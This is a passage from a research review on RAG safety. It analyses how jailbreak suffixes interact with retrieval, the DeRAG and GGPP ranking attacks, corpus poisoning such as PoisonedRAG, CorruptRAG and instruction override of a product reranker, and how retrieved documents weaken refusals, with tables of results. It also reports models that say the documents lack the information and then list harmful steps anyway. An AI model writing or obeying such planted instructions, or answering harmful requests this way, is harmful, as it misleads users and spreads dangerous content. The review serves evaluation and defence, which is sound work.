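When the attack suffix is added to the question, a passage that contains the suffix word and only one word from the question outranks passages that match the whole question. Without the suffix, that passage would never have come near the top. If words occur independently across the corpus, about six of the 200 passages with the suffix word also contain at least one question word, which is enough to replace the entire top five.

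This example favours drift because its best passages mention each question word only once, whereas passages about a topic usually repeat its vocabulary. A passage that uses all three question words three times each would score 21.8 and keep its place. Real questions also tend to have more than three useful words, and every extra match makes a good passage harder to displace.

The effect of a real suffix depends on how the search index splits it into words. A GCG suffix is a string of word fragments, punctuation and symbols. Many of the fragments may run together into strings that no passage contains. These add nothing to any passage's score, so the suffix could leave the ranking unchanged. But one fragment that happens to be a surname or a foreign word could dominate the search. AutoDAN's suffixes consist of readable English, so most of their words probably have modest weights, but several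 such words together can still shift the results towards a new subject. Either method could plausibly cause more drift.

An and colleagues didn't report how many of the five passages changed, or whether attacks failed more often when more of them changed. They also didn't test a dense retriever, where every token can shift the query's vector, even a token that appears in no document.

The best evidence that short additions can move a dense retriever's rankings comes from attacks designed to do it. The method in *DeRAG* picks a wrong document and searches for a suffix of at most five tokens that brings it into the top k. The search minimises

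L(s) = max(0, τₖ − sim(q + s, d*))

where d* is the chosen document, sim is the similarity between its vector and the vector of the query with suffix s, and τₖ is the similarity of the document in kth place. The loss reaches zero once the chosen document is in the top k. The method keeps a population of suffixes, combines them at random, and retains a new one when its loss is no higher than the old one's. This requires only the retriever's scores. With a few hundred calls to the retriever per attack, *DeRAG* reports high success rates at placing the wrong document in the top 20, the top ten and even first place. The suffixes often consisted of obscure or foreign tokens with no connection to the question, which sounds a lot like GCG's output.

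*DeRAG* uses an earlier method, Gradient-Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP), as a benchmark. GGPP, which needs access to the retriever's gradients, adds a short prefix to the query to move its vector towards a chosen wrong passage and away from the right one. *DeRAG* reports that this often ranks the wrong passage first.

Both methods show that a few well-chosen tokens can change a ranking substantially. The tokens in a jailbreak suffix are chosen for their effect on the generator, so their effect on retrieval is accidental and probably smaller. In *DeRAG*, similarity to the chosen document rose steadily when the query's vector moved in the most sensitive direction and stayed flat when it moved at right angles to that direction. An accidental shift will seldom line up with the most sensitive direction for a particular document. The attack can still fail without that alignment, because any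 five new passages will spoil the match with the prompt used to find the suffix. The dense-retrieval tests also used BERT, a general-purpose text encoder, and an encoder trained for search might be harder to manipulate.

Retrieval drift changes the prompt, but the attack fails only if the suffix is sensitive to the change. A suffix that worked with any five paragraphs would still work if every retrieved document were replaced. Drift and overfitting are therefore partly the same problem, and a tester could reduce the loss by addressing either. The exception is when the new documents don't help answer the question and the model declines for lack of information, which could happen however robust the suffix is.

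### Documents that prompt a refusal

The content of a document can also make a model refuse. To study this, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a benchmark called RagRefuse. It pairs harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, in 15 arrangements of harmless and harmful text. The harmful passages are answers to dangerous requests, taken from existing safety datasets. The benchmark has 2,970 examples in areas such as medicine, chemistry, law and finance, and Maskey and colleagues tested two models on 495 of them.

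Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, compared with 4.7% for Qwen1.5-7B. The documents seem to have caused most of Llama's refusals. Llama seldom refused when all the passages were harmless, and mixing in harmful ones roughly doubled the rate. Using seven passages instead of three, in the same kind of arrangement, led to about 20–25% more refusals. Chemistry questions were affected most, followed by medical and legal ones.

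Some of these refusals may have been correct reports that the documents didn't contain the answer, rather than reactions to danger. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and when all the passages are harmful, they are unlikely to contain the answer to a harmless question. The model that labelled the replies had instructions to count a statement that the question can't be answered as an indirect refusal, so these reports could have added to the 53.4%. Qwen's low rate doesn't rule this out, because Qwen may have answered from its own knowledge despite being told to use only the passages.

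It is doubtful that this applies to An and colleagues' attacks. Only 5.3% of the document sets they retrieved for harmful questions contained a harmful answer, so passages like those in RagRefuse were rare. Across all their questions, documents made most models less likely to refuse. But the model had refused all 50 attacked requests even with documents, so documents that encourage refusal could be overrepresented among the documents for those requests.

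Maskey and colleagues didn't test text that falls between harmless passages and explicit instructions for doing harm, such as accounts of crimes, descriptions of weapons, and histories of poisonings. Wikipedia has a lot of this text, and BM25 would often return it for a harmful request. It might lead the model to treat the request as dangerous, or as an ordinary research question. For now, this is the weakest of the explanations.

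### An experiment to separate the causes

A tester could separate most of these effects by taking suffixes found on the plain model and trying each one in a series of prompts that changes one thing at a time.

| Step | Prompt | Likely reason for a drop at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plain prompt used in the search | Starting point |
| 2 | The RAG instruction with no documents | The suffix depends on the old instruction |
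| 3 | The RAG instruction with five harmless passages on unrelated topics | The extra text weakens the suffix |
| 4 | Five passages retrieved with the original question | The content of the passages prompts refusals |
| 5 | Five passages retrieved with the question and suffix | The suffix has changed the documents |

The tester would use An and colleagues' version of the instruction that also lets the model use its own knowledge, so that it doesn't refuse at steps 2 and 3 for lack of information.

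If attack success dropped at step 4, the tester would need to check further, since a suffix might fail there just because relevant passages differ from irrelevant ones. The tester could replace any passage about crime or danger with a harmless passage of the same length on a related subject. If the attacks recovered, the content of the original passages had caused the drop. At step 5 the tester would also count how many of the five passages had changed and check whether attacks failed more often as that number rose. Running that step with both BM25 and a dense retriever would show whether the choice of retriever matters.

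The target phrase needs a separate comparison. The tester would run two searches on the prompt from step 4, one aimed at "Here is" and one at "Based on the provided documents, I will", and test both sets of suffixes on that same prompt. Since nothing else differs, the difference in their success rates would show how much aiming at the wrong opening weakens the attack. It would also help to record how the failed replies begin, because many replies starting with "Based on the provided documents, I cannot" would suggest that the suffix stopped influencing the model after the opening phrase.

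Most of this takes little computation. An and colleagues' design produces 250 suffixes for each method and model, so testing two methods on two models with five prompts requires 5,000 replies, and only the target-phrase comparison needs new searches. The main difficulty is that a suffix that fails at step 2 can't be used to test steps 3 to 5. If most suffixes fail early, few will be left to test the later causes, which will then look unimportant. To avoid this, researchers can search for a second group of suffixes with documents in place, start testing them at step 4, and follow them to step 5, as An and colleagues did.

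Measurements inside the model could reveal a weakened suffix even when the final answer stays the same. Park and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-2-13B's internal state just before it began to reply, and it distinguished successful from failed attacks with a score of about 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They caution that this is a correlation and doesn't show what causes a refusal. Tracking the classifier's output and the suffix's share of attention at the closing markers from step 1 to step 5 would show whether documents weaken a suffix gradually or make it fail all at once.

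## Does a failed attack mean the retrieval system is safer?

A failed attack does not mean the retrieval system is safer. A RAG system that resists an adversarial suffix may still answer people who ask for something harmful in plain words. In their largest experiment, An and colleagues put harmful questions without suffixes to eleven models, and eight of them gave clearly more unsafe answers when they had documents. In a benchmark from September 2026, however, harmless documents made only one of five models clearly less safe.

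### Asking without an attack prompt

An and colleagues took 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets and sorted them into 16 categories of risk, including malware, fraud and misinformation. Each model answered the questions with and without five Wikipedia passages. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier made by Meta, then labelled each answer safe or unsafe. It was given the question and the answer but not the passages.

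The table covers the setting where the models had to use only the passages. A set of passages is "safe" if none of the five contains a harmful answer to the question. The last column is calculated from the two before it, weighted by how often each kind of set came up (94.7% safe, 5.3% unsafe).

| Model | Unsafe answers, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents | With documents, overall |
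|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-7B-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
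| Mistral-7B-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

Llama-3-8B gave about 17 unsafe answers without documents and more than 500 with them. Without documents, its unsafe answers fell into only seven of the 16 categories, mostly unlicensed legal advice, malware and personal financial advice. With documents, they covered all 16, including misinformation and political campaigning, where the model had looked safe. Zephyr, a version of Mistral without safety alignment, barely changed because it was already unsafe without documents.

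An and colleagues' safety rankings of the models with and without documents were mostly the same. The rank correlation between the two works out at about 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without documents will probably also be the safest with them.

That is reasonable advice for avoiding Zephyr, but it helps much less in choosing among the safest models. Without documents, four models refused nearly every question and gave unsafe answers to at most 0.5%, so a developer would have had little reason to prefer one over another. With documents, their rates of unsafe answers ranged from 1.0% to 9.2%. Testing without documents can therefore identify the bad models, but it doesn't show how safe a good one will be with retrieval.

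### Safe documents, unsafe answers

Llama-3-8B gave 81.8% of its unsafe answers when the retrieved set of passages was safe, so unsafe documents can't explain most of them. Wikipedia does have articles on poisons, bombs and computer viruses, which a model might repeat. But removing every unsafe passage would lower Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to 7.9%, assuming it then answered the affected questions unsafely as often as the others.

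This depends on the passages being labeled correctly. An and colleagues called a passage unsafe only when both Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B flagged it, then checked the flagged passages by hand and removed false alarms. Unsafe passages that either model missed stayed labeled safe, so the true share of unsafe sets is probably above 5.3%.

It would have to be far higher than that to explain the result, though. Suppose Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time with safe documents, the same rate as with no documents, and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones. An overall rate of 9.2% would then require about 29% of the document sets to be unsafe. The two judges would have missed more than four-fifths of those sets, which seems unlikely.

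The rise from 7.9% to 31.5% with unsafe documents is harder to interpret. Most of the unsafe passages concerned malware, one of Llama-3-8B's weakest subjects even without documents, so some of the rise may come from the questions rather than the passages.

An and colleagues read a sample of unsafe answers that models gave when the documents were safe. Sometimes the model repurposed the documents. For example, when asked for a political speech that would mislead the public, Llama-3-8B received passages explaining why people deny climate change, and it seems to have turned some of those explanations into arguments for the speech. At other times the model used knowledge from its training, although it was told to use only the documents.

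Llama-3-8B showed both behaviours when asked for a guide to escaping the police by car. It refused the request without documents, but wrote the guide when the retriever supplied passages on the history of car chases, a legal debate about them, a wanted bank robber and Second World War fighter planes. Most of the advice was not in the passages. The only point taken from them was about a device that police use to track cars, which the guide presented as a help to the driver.

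These answers are not especially dangerous. The guide also recommended surrendering, and the speech came with a note that it was fictional. Such replies count as much as working instructions for a weapon in a percentage of unsafe answers, so a higher percentage is better evidence that the system refuses less often than that its answers would do more harm.

An and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in safety training, which mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests that are made directly. When a model instead treats the request as a task of summarising sources, it may not refuse, and once it starts to answer, it may add information from its training that isn't in the sources. They offer this as a guess and call for research on the mechanism.

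This is puzzling because, on harmless questions, Llama-3-8B almost never went beyond its documents. But the documents in that test were random, so they gave the model nothing to build on. Passages about car chases may be enough for the model to start writing a guide to car chases, even if they contain none of the advice.

A single passage was enough to change the models' behaviour noticeably, and adding more generally made unsafe answers more likely. This could be because the input was longer or because it contained more text on a dangerous subject. An and colleagues' design can't separate the two, since their harmful questions always came with passages the retriever had chosen as relevant.

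### A model can look safe by reading badly

Gemma-7B seems slightly safer with retrieval. Its rate of unsafe answers fell from 3.4% without documents to 2.9% with them, which made it the second-safest model in the retrieval setting.

A failed attack may only mean that the model is bad at using retrieved passages. An and colleagues tested eleven models on harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. Gemma-7B answered 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, often because it failed to recognize that the passages contained the answer. The other ten models answered 63.6% to 77.8% correctly and declined less than 5%. Gemma's apparent safety came largely from using the passages poorly, so a developer who replaced it with a model that uses them better could lose that safety without changing anything else.

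Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the more encouraging exception, had the best accuracy on harmless questions (77.8%) and the lowest rate of unsafe answers with documents. So using documents well doesn't have to make a model less safe, although even Claude's rate of unsafe answers roughly tripled from a very low base.

### Separating the answer from the topic

In An and colleagues' experiment, the retriever selected the passages each model received, which varied in both topic and content. *RAG-Safety-Bench* has no retriever, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser could control both. They supplied no documents, random documents, a Wikipedia article that contained at least part of the harmful answer, or articles on the same topic that didn't contain the answer. For a question about a particular explosive device, a same-topic article might describe blast walls.

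Another model checked whether each set of documents answered its question. It judged that the answer-bearing articles fully answered 57.8% of the 346 questions and partly answered the rest. A question was kept only if its same-topic articles didn't help answer it at all.

The table shows how often two of the five models gave the expected answer to a harmful question. This measures accuracy rather than whether the answers were judged harmful.

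| Documents supplied | Llama-3.1-8B, accurate answers | Qwen-2.5-7B, accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| An article containing the answer | 41.3% | 82.9% |
| Articles on the same topic without the answer | 4.3% | 17.3% |
| Random harmless articles | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Out of 346 questions, Llama answered about 22 accurately on its own and 143 when it had an article with the answer. Qwen went from about 55 to 287. As expected, articles on the same topic that didn't contain the answer made almost no difference to accuracy, with Llama losing seven correct answers and Qwen gaining five.

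Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three safety judges rated it unsafe. Harm and accuracy often went together, but not always. A response could give the expected answer and still be judged safe, for example when it described a historical event or presented the information as educational, though some of those responses probably should have been judged unsafe. A response could also be harmful without being accurate if the model offered a different dangerous method from the one in the reference answer.

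All five models gave their most harmful responses when given articles that contained the answer. Harm generally rose most on technical subjects such as explosives, radiological and chemical weapons, drugs and cyberattacks. When the articles were only on the same topic, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as harmful as they were with no documents, or less so. Phi-4-14B was slightly more harmful than with no documents, but its level of harm was still very low. Only Qwen was clearly more harmful.

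The results with random articles are evidence against the idea that long prompts weaken refusals by themselves. These articles could be as long as the same-topic articles, up to about 12,000 characters each, but they gave the safest results throughout, and no model became less safe with them. Models sometimes declined only because they lacked information, but if length alone weakened refusals, there should have been at least some more harmful answers.

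Qwen behaved much as Llama-3-8B did in An and colleagues' tests. Without articles, it refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent. With same-topic articles, it responded that they didn't contain the information, then listed steps that didn't come from them. With random articles, it responded only that the information was missing.

Qwen's results also show that a model's safety ranking can change when retrieval is added. It was the third-safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe when given either articles containing the answer or articles on the same topic. Phi-4-14B and Llama-3.1-8B were the two safest both with and without retrieval, which agrees with the ranking result from 2025.

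The benchmark gave less support to the idea that poor reading explains apparent safety. All five models answered harmless questions well when the documents contained the answer, with accuracy between 82.4% and 91.9%. The better readers actually tended to answer fewer harmful questions (a correlation of −0.70), but with five models this could easily be chance. The test is also weak because the reading scores covered a small range, and none of the models read as badly as Gemma-7B had. Its successor, Gemma-3-12B, read well and accurately answered 74.9% of the harmful questions when the documents contained the answer.

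### Why the two studies differ

Both studies found that documents containing a harmful answer make models less safe. For documents without one, An and colleagues found large increases in unsafe responses in most models, but Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear increase in one of five models.

The most likely reason is that the two studies used different kinds of requests. An and colleagues' collection includes requests to write harmful text, such as the misleading speech. *RAG-Safety-Bench* contains only questions that a Wikipedia article can answer, and by design it excludes requests for harmful text and for specialised advice, such as legal advice. Those exclusions cover several of the categories in which Llama-3-8B was weakest, with or without documents.

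If someone asks a factual question, such as which material a device uses, and the articles don't contain the answer, a model that follows its instructions will reply that the information is missing. A request for a speech doesn't depend on any particular fact, so the model can use any passages about the politics of climate change and invent the rest.

This explanation is incomplete if it rests on subject alone, because Llama-3-8B's rate rose in all 16 of An and colleagues' categories, including malware, which the newer benchmark also covers. But a request about malware can ask the model to write a tutorial or to state one fact, and the form of the request may matter more than its subject. A fairly simple test would be to rewrite each of the benchmark's questions as a request for a guide or a speech on the same subject and supply the same articles.

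The studies also define safe documents differently. *RAG-Safety-Bench* counts an article with half the answer as answer-bearing. An and colleagues' judges looked for unsafe answers in the passages and could well have marked a passage with a useful fragment as safe. If so, some of the effects they attribute to safe documents would count in *RAG-Safety-Bench* as effects of having part of the answer.

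The two studies have no models in common, but Llama-3-8B in one is similar to Llama-3.1-8B in the other. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% with safe documents, while Llama-3.1-8B showed no such rise with same-topic articles. Models this similar probably wouldn't differ so much on the same test, which is another reason to suspect that the results differ because the studies used different requests.

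In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, with and without relevant web pages pasted into the prompt. They scored responses from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. Adding the pages raised Qwen's average score from 1.97 to 3.03 and Llama's from 1.76 to 2.10. The pages ranged from warnings to instructions, so some contained help with the request.

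When the models fetched the pages with a tool, even relevant pages that argued against the harmful act raised the average score across eight models from 1.80 to 2.25. With pages on unrelated topics, the average was 1.72. The warnings again had a strong effect on Qwen, while Llama's increase was too small to be reliable. Qwen's sensitivity to topic therefore appears in two independent studies, and in both, the relevance of the text seems to matter more than its length. Among closed models, the warning pages had an effect of less than a tenth of a point on GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude, but a larger effect on two Gemini models.

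In these results, relevant but harmless documents weaken refusals in some models, probably more for open-ended requests than for factual ones. Documents that contain the answer weaken refusals much more generally. The results don't support the broader claim that retrieval itself makes models less safe.

### When the corpus contains harmful answers

A company's files, a collection of forum posts or the open web may contain much more direct answers to harmful requests than Wikipedia does, and a good retriever will find them.

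BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy tested this in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval* (2025), using 520 requests from AdvBench, another widely used collection. They used a model without strong safety training to write a harmful text for each request, then cut the texts into short passages and mixed them with text from Wikipedia. They then ran six dense retrievers on the requests.

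The best retriever, LLM2Vec, ranked a passage written for the right request first for 61.35% of harmful requests. The oldest, DPR, did so for 15.96%. All four retrievers built on large language models had a correct passage in the top five for at least 78% of requests. Two of those four, LLM2Vec and Promptriever, started from language models with safety training, but this did little to stop them from finding harmful text. In general, the retrievers that were better at harmless questions were also better at harmful ones, because finding the right passage takes the same skill in both cases.

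BehnamGhader and colleagues next gave the retrieved passages to three generators. With ten passages in the prompt, a safety judge flagged 67.12% of Llama-3-8B's responses as harmful. The same model had given unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with safe Wikipedia passages and 31.5% of the time with unsafe ones. The three figures come from different sets of requests and different versions of the judge, so the differences between them are only rough, but the increase is consistent with the rest of the evidence.

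The 67.12% is probably close to a worst case. The planted texts were answers written for the experiment, and most of the passages that reached the generator were harmful. BehnamGhader and colleagues also point out that retrievers may favour text written by language models, which would make these passages easier to find than harmful text written by people. Still, the experiment shows why a result obtained with BM25 and Wikipedia may not hold after a developer changes the corpus or switches to a better retriever, even if the generator stays the same.

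Harmful passages can also have the opposite effect. In Maskey and colleagues' tests, such passages made Llama refuse harmless questions more often. The results are compatible because the passages in those tests didn't answer the question and might only have signalled danger, whereas the planted passages gave the model exactly what the user had asked for.

Developers often add a guardrail, a separate model that screens questions or answers, and they may test it without documents as well. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) gave five guardrails the same harmful questions with and without retrieved passages, using BM25 and Wikipedia as An and colleagues had. The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, and 72% of those changes turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. For guardrails that screen answers, the verdict changed in 8.4% of cases. A guardrail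 that receives only the user's question avoids this problem, but many systems could easily pass it the whole prompt. Safety without retrieved documents is therefore a poor guarantee of safety with them, for both the generator and the guardrail.

### How refusals can weaken while suffixes fail

Documents make a model more willing to answer harmful questions, but they also make attacks on it less successful. These findings are compatible partly because An and colleagues attacked only requests the model refused both with and without documents, which excluded those it answered only when it had documents. The other reason has to do with the nature of the attack suffix.

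In a hypothetical model of an attack, each request has some level of resistance, and the language model answers when the push from an adversarial suffix exceeds it. Without a suffix, the push is zero. Adding retrieved documents can lower the resistance a little but reduce the push a lot, because the search optimized the suffix for a prompt without those documents. The attack can then fail even though the request meets less resistance than before.

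| | Plain model | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Request A: resistance | 10 | 7 |
| Request A: push from a suffix found on the plain model | 12 | 4 |
| Request A: result with the suffix | Answered | Refused |
| Request B: resistance | 2 | −1 |
| Request B: result with no suffix | Refused | Answered |

The documents have made the model less resistant to both requests. The attack on A fails anyway, because the suffix has weakened more than the model's resistance has. Anyone can now get an answer to B by asking directly.

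Real refusals depend on more than a single number, but this simplified picture leads to a testable prediction. If documents lower the resistance of requests like A, a new search run with the documents in place should need fewer steps than a search on the plain model. An and colleagues gave GCG 1,000 steps and AutoDAN 200, but didn't report how soon the searches succeeded. To test the prediction, researchers would only need to log the step at which the attack first succeeded for each request.

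The prediction could be wrong. The attacked requests were ones that Llama-3-8B still refused after reading the documents, and the documents may have left its resistance to those requests unchanged or raised it. Searches for suffixes would then take as long as before, or longer. The RAG system would be stronger on the requests it still refuses, but it would also answer some that it used to refuse, and a tester who tried only old suffixes would miss that weakness.

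## Do attacks placed in documents survive retrieval and reranking?

Some attacks survive retrieval and reranking. Those that remain most effective are passages that a language model writes around the question a user is likely to ask. A fixed instruction pasted into a document loses most of its effect before it reaches the generator. Gradient-based attacks, the ones most similar to GCG, did badly in the main test, but most of them were already failing before the retrieval step.

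### Two conditions for a planted document

In a corpus-side attack, the attacker's text has to get into the prompt without the user's help. For PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack, to succeed, the system must retrieve the planted text, and the text must then lead the generator to the attacker's answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes how each planted text has one part for each of these steps. The first part is the expected question itself, or wording tuned to the retriever if the attacker has its parameters. The second is a passage that another language model writes and that leads that same model to give the false answer.

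Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, write similar conditions as two inequalities. For a question q with correct answer a, a planted passage d′ has to beat an ordinary relevant passage d on both:

s(q, d′) / s(q, d) > 1

P(a | q, d′) / P(a | q, d) < 1

Here, s is the retriever's similarity score and P is the probability that the generator gives the correct answer. An attack can meet one condition without meeting the other. On 100 questions from Natural Questions, one version of PoisonedRAG without access to the retriever met the first condition 39.2% of the time and the second 54.0% of the time. It met both only 19.8% of the time, close to the 21% expected if the two were independent.

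Meeting both conditions still doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. With access to the retriever, PoisonedRAG met both for 89.8% of passages, yet GPT-4o answered 83% of the questions exactly right, compared with 82% without an attack. The second condition is a weak test because the correct answer can become less probable and still be the most probable one. Li and colleagues' own method, which tunes each passage for both conditions at once, lowered accuracy to between 50% and 71%.

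### One attack, stage by stage

*Can It Reach the Generator?* gives the most detailed account of where planted attacks fail. The researchers tested seven attacks meant to make a shopping assistant recommend a particular product. For each query, a retriever picked ten products, a reranker reordered them, and the generator read the top five and recommended three. Qwen3-8B served as both reranker and generator. The researchers ran the attacks on 200 queries with BM25 and 200 with a dense retriever.

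They recorded three indicators for each attack:

- **Retrieval survival:** the attacked product is among the ten that the retriever picks.
- **Reranking exposure:** it is among the five that the generator reads.
- **Generation success:** its title appears among the three recommendations.

Each indicator requires the one before it. In the frozen-context test, the researchers put the attacked description into a fixed list of ten, so retrieval survival was always 100%. In the end-to-end test, they put it into the corpus, re-indexed it and ran the whole pipeline.

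The simplest attack, instruction override, adds the same text to any product description, telling the model to treat that product as the most relevant. The table shows its results with BM25 for products that the reranker placed tenth before the attack.

| Share of attacked products | Frozen context | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 100% | 50.5% |
| Shown to the generator | 65.0% | 15.5% |
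| Recommended | 41.0% | 12.0% |

Dividing each figure by the one above it gives the share that passed each stage:

Frozen context: 1.00 × 0.65 × 0.63 ≈ 0.41

End to end: 0.505 × 0.31 × 0.77 ≈ 0.12

Retrieval removed about half of the attacked products. If the others had done as well as in the frozen test, the attack would have succeeded about 21% of the time. The rest of the loss came at the reranker, which forwarded 31% of the products it received instead of 65%. The generator recommended a slightly larger share of the attacked products it received, so it didn't cause the drop.

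BM25's formula helps explain the loss at retrieval because it lowers the scores of long documents. Suppose an attack doubles the length of a product description of average length, adding text that makes the product sound important to a language model but contains none of the query's words. With the usual constants, a query word that occurs once in the description then contributes 29% less to the description's score.

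The attacked product's position may explain part of the loss at the reranker. The frozen test always put the product in the last of the ten slots, where this reranker was easiest to sway, while in the end-to-end test the retriever chose the slot. When the researchers moved the same products from the tenth slot to the sixth, the share that instruction override got into the reranker's top three fell from 66.2% to 31.2%. The surviving products may also have differed from the ones that dropped out, so the multiplication shows where the losses occurred but not all of their causes.

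### Attacks that a language model writes

Three of the other attacks use a language model to write the added text and revise it over several rounds. CORE-review imitates a customer review, and CORE-reason imitates a reasoned buying guide. TAP tries several persuasive approaches and develops those that move the product up the list.

These attacks held up much better. For products that started in tenth place, the attacks survived retrieval 88% to 95% of the time, averaged over the two retrievers. Generation success across the three fell only from 54% in the frozen test to 47% end to end.

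The exception was CORE-reason, whose success rate rose from 44.5% to 48.0% with BM25 and from 54.5% to 59.0% with the dense retriever. *Can It Reach the Generator?* attributes this to the attack text repeating the user's query, which makes the product look more relevant. Repetition can raise a BM25 score despite the penalty for length. When the invented description doubles in length and uses a query word four times instead of once, that word contributes about 44% more to the score.

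These gains are small enough to be due to chance. The results for products that started in sixth place are more convincing. With the dense retriever, CORE-reason rose from 55.0% to 75.5% and CORE-review from 56.0% to 67.5%. Both also rose with BM25.

The reranker can also help an attacker. It is a language model that reads the product descriptions, so persuasive text can influence it as well as the generator. With a fixed list of ten products, adding the reranker raised success across the seven attacks by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Then cutting the list to the top five lowered average success by 4.6 points. TAP's success fell by 17 points after the cut because it often moved a product up the list but not into the top five.

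A filter between the retriever and the generator might catch attacks that survive ranking. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, detected instruction override well but missed nearly every CORE attack. After further training on attacked descriptions from 104 queries, it caught most examples of all seven attacks. In a realistic mix of about one attacked product for every nine clean ones, about 29% of its alarms were false. The training and the test used the same seven attack methods, so a new method might evade it more often.

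### Do frozen tests overstate attacks?

*Can It Reach the Generator?* concludes that earlier evaluations substantially overstated how well these attacks work and that gradient-based ones mostly fail before reaching the generator, but its own numbers support a narrower conclusion.

Earlier studies gave the attacked document directly to the generator, skipping both retrieval and reranking. The frozen test described above skips only retrieval. The researchers also ran the older kind of test in an experiment on position. The table compares all three tests for products in tenth place, with results averaged over the two retrievers.

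| Attack | Straight to the generator | Frozen list with reranker | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 1.0–2.2% | 1.3–2.3% | 0.8–2.0% |
| Average of all seven | 21.9% | 30.0% | 22.7% |

The frozen test with a reranker overstated the average, while the older kind of test gave nearly the same average as the full pipeline. However, the older test overstated TAP by nearly a factor of two and understated both CORE attacks. For products in sixth place, the frozen test with a reranker and the full pipeline both averaged about 33%. A frozen test can therefore overstate or understate results, and it can rank the attacks in the wrong order. TAP was clearly the strongest attack when the generator read the product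 list directly, but it was third in the full pipeline.

The gradient-based attacks at tenth place failed even without retrieval, so retrieval can't have caused their failure. With a frozen list and a reranker, none of them succeeded more than 2.5% of the time with either retriever. They did lose about a quarter of their documents at retrieval, but those documents would rarely have led to a recommendation anyway. At sixth place, the attacks did somewhat better when the generator read the list directly, with 11.5% to 13.5% of the products recommended, though some of those products may have earned a recommendation on their merits. Adding the reranker, still with a frozen list, removed most of that advantage.

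These attacks had favourable conditions because the researchers optimised them against the same model that served as reranker and generator. It isn't clear why they did so much worse than in the papers that introduced them. The researchers halved the number of search steps for one of the three attacks to save computing time, but a check on 50 queries suggested that more steps would have helped little.

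These results all come from one model and one kind of task. The researchers chose Qwen3-8B partly because earlier work had found it vulnerable, and a more resistant reranker might have stopped more of the persuasive texts. The system also read only titles and short descriptions, whereas a real shop could use ratings and sales figures, which are harder for a seller to fake.

### Competition from correct documents

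A planted document also has to compete with the other documents in the corpus. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a benchmark of 13 poisoning attacks and seven defences. Some of the attacks try to make the system give a particular false answer, and others try to make it refuse to answer. Each experiment used 100 questions, a dense retriever that returned five texts, and GPT-4o-mini as the generator by default.

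They ran the attacks on five standard question-answering datasets, then on larger versions with either five or 30 added texts supporting the right answer to each targeted question. The table gives the results for four attacks on Natural Questions. "Planted" is the share of the five retrieved texts that came from the attacker, and "success" is the share of questions that got the attacker's answer.

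| Attack | Original corpus: planted, success | Five correct texts added: planted, success | 30 correct texts added: planted, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, no retriever access | 96%, 62% | 48%, 11% | 19%, 3% |
| Prompt injection, no retriever access | 91%, 94% | 20%, 16% | 8%, 8% |
| CorruptRAG-AS | 86%, 89% | 7%, 14% | 0%, 0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 95%, 88% | 40%, 50% | 17%, 20% |

In the original corpus, nearly everything the generator read came from the attacker. Judging by the scores, each attack planted five texts per question, as many as the system retrieved. The planted texts had almost no competition, so this was close to a frozen-context test even though the retriever was running.

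Adding correct texts weakened every attack, but the size of the drop depended on more than how many planted texts were retrieved. With five correct texts added, PoisonedRAG's texts made up a larger share of the retrieved texts than CorruptRAG-AK's did, but PoisonedRAG succeeded less than a quarter as often. CorruptRAG-AK includes both the correct answer and the false one in a passage that reads like reference material, and Zhang and colleagues credit its success to making each text effective on its own.

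Results on the larger corpora may overstate how much correct information protects a system. Zhang and colleagues began each correct text they added with the targeted question, as many of the attacks do to rank highly. A page of frequently asked questions might have that format, but most text in an ordinary corpus doesn't.

Another of their experiments changed PoisonedRAG's second condition while barely affecting the first. When GPT-4.1 wrote the persuasive part instead of GPT-4o-mini, the attack's success rate on Natural Questions rose from 62% to 84%, even though the planted share fell from 96% to 93%. Retrieval scores alone would not have shown the improvement.

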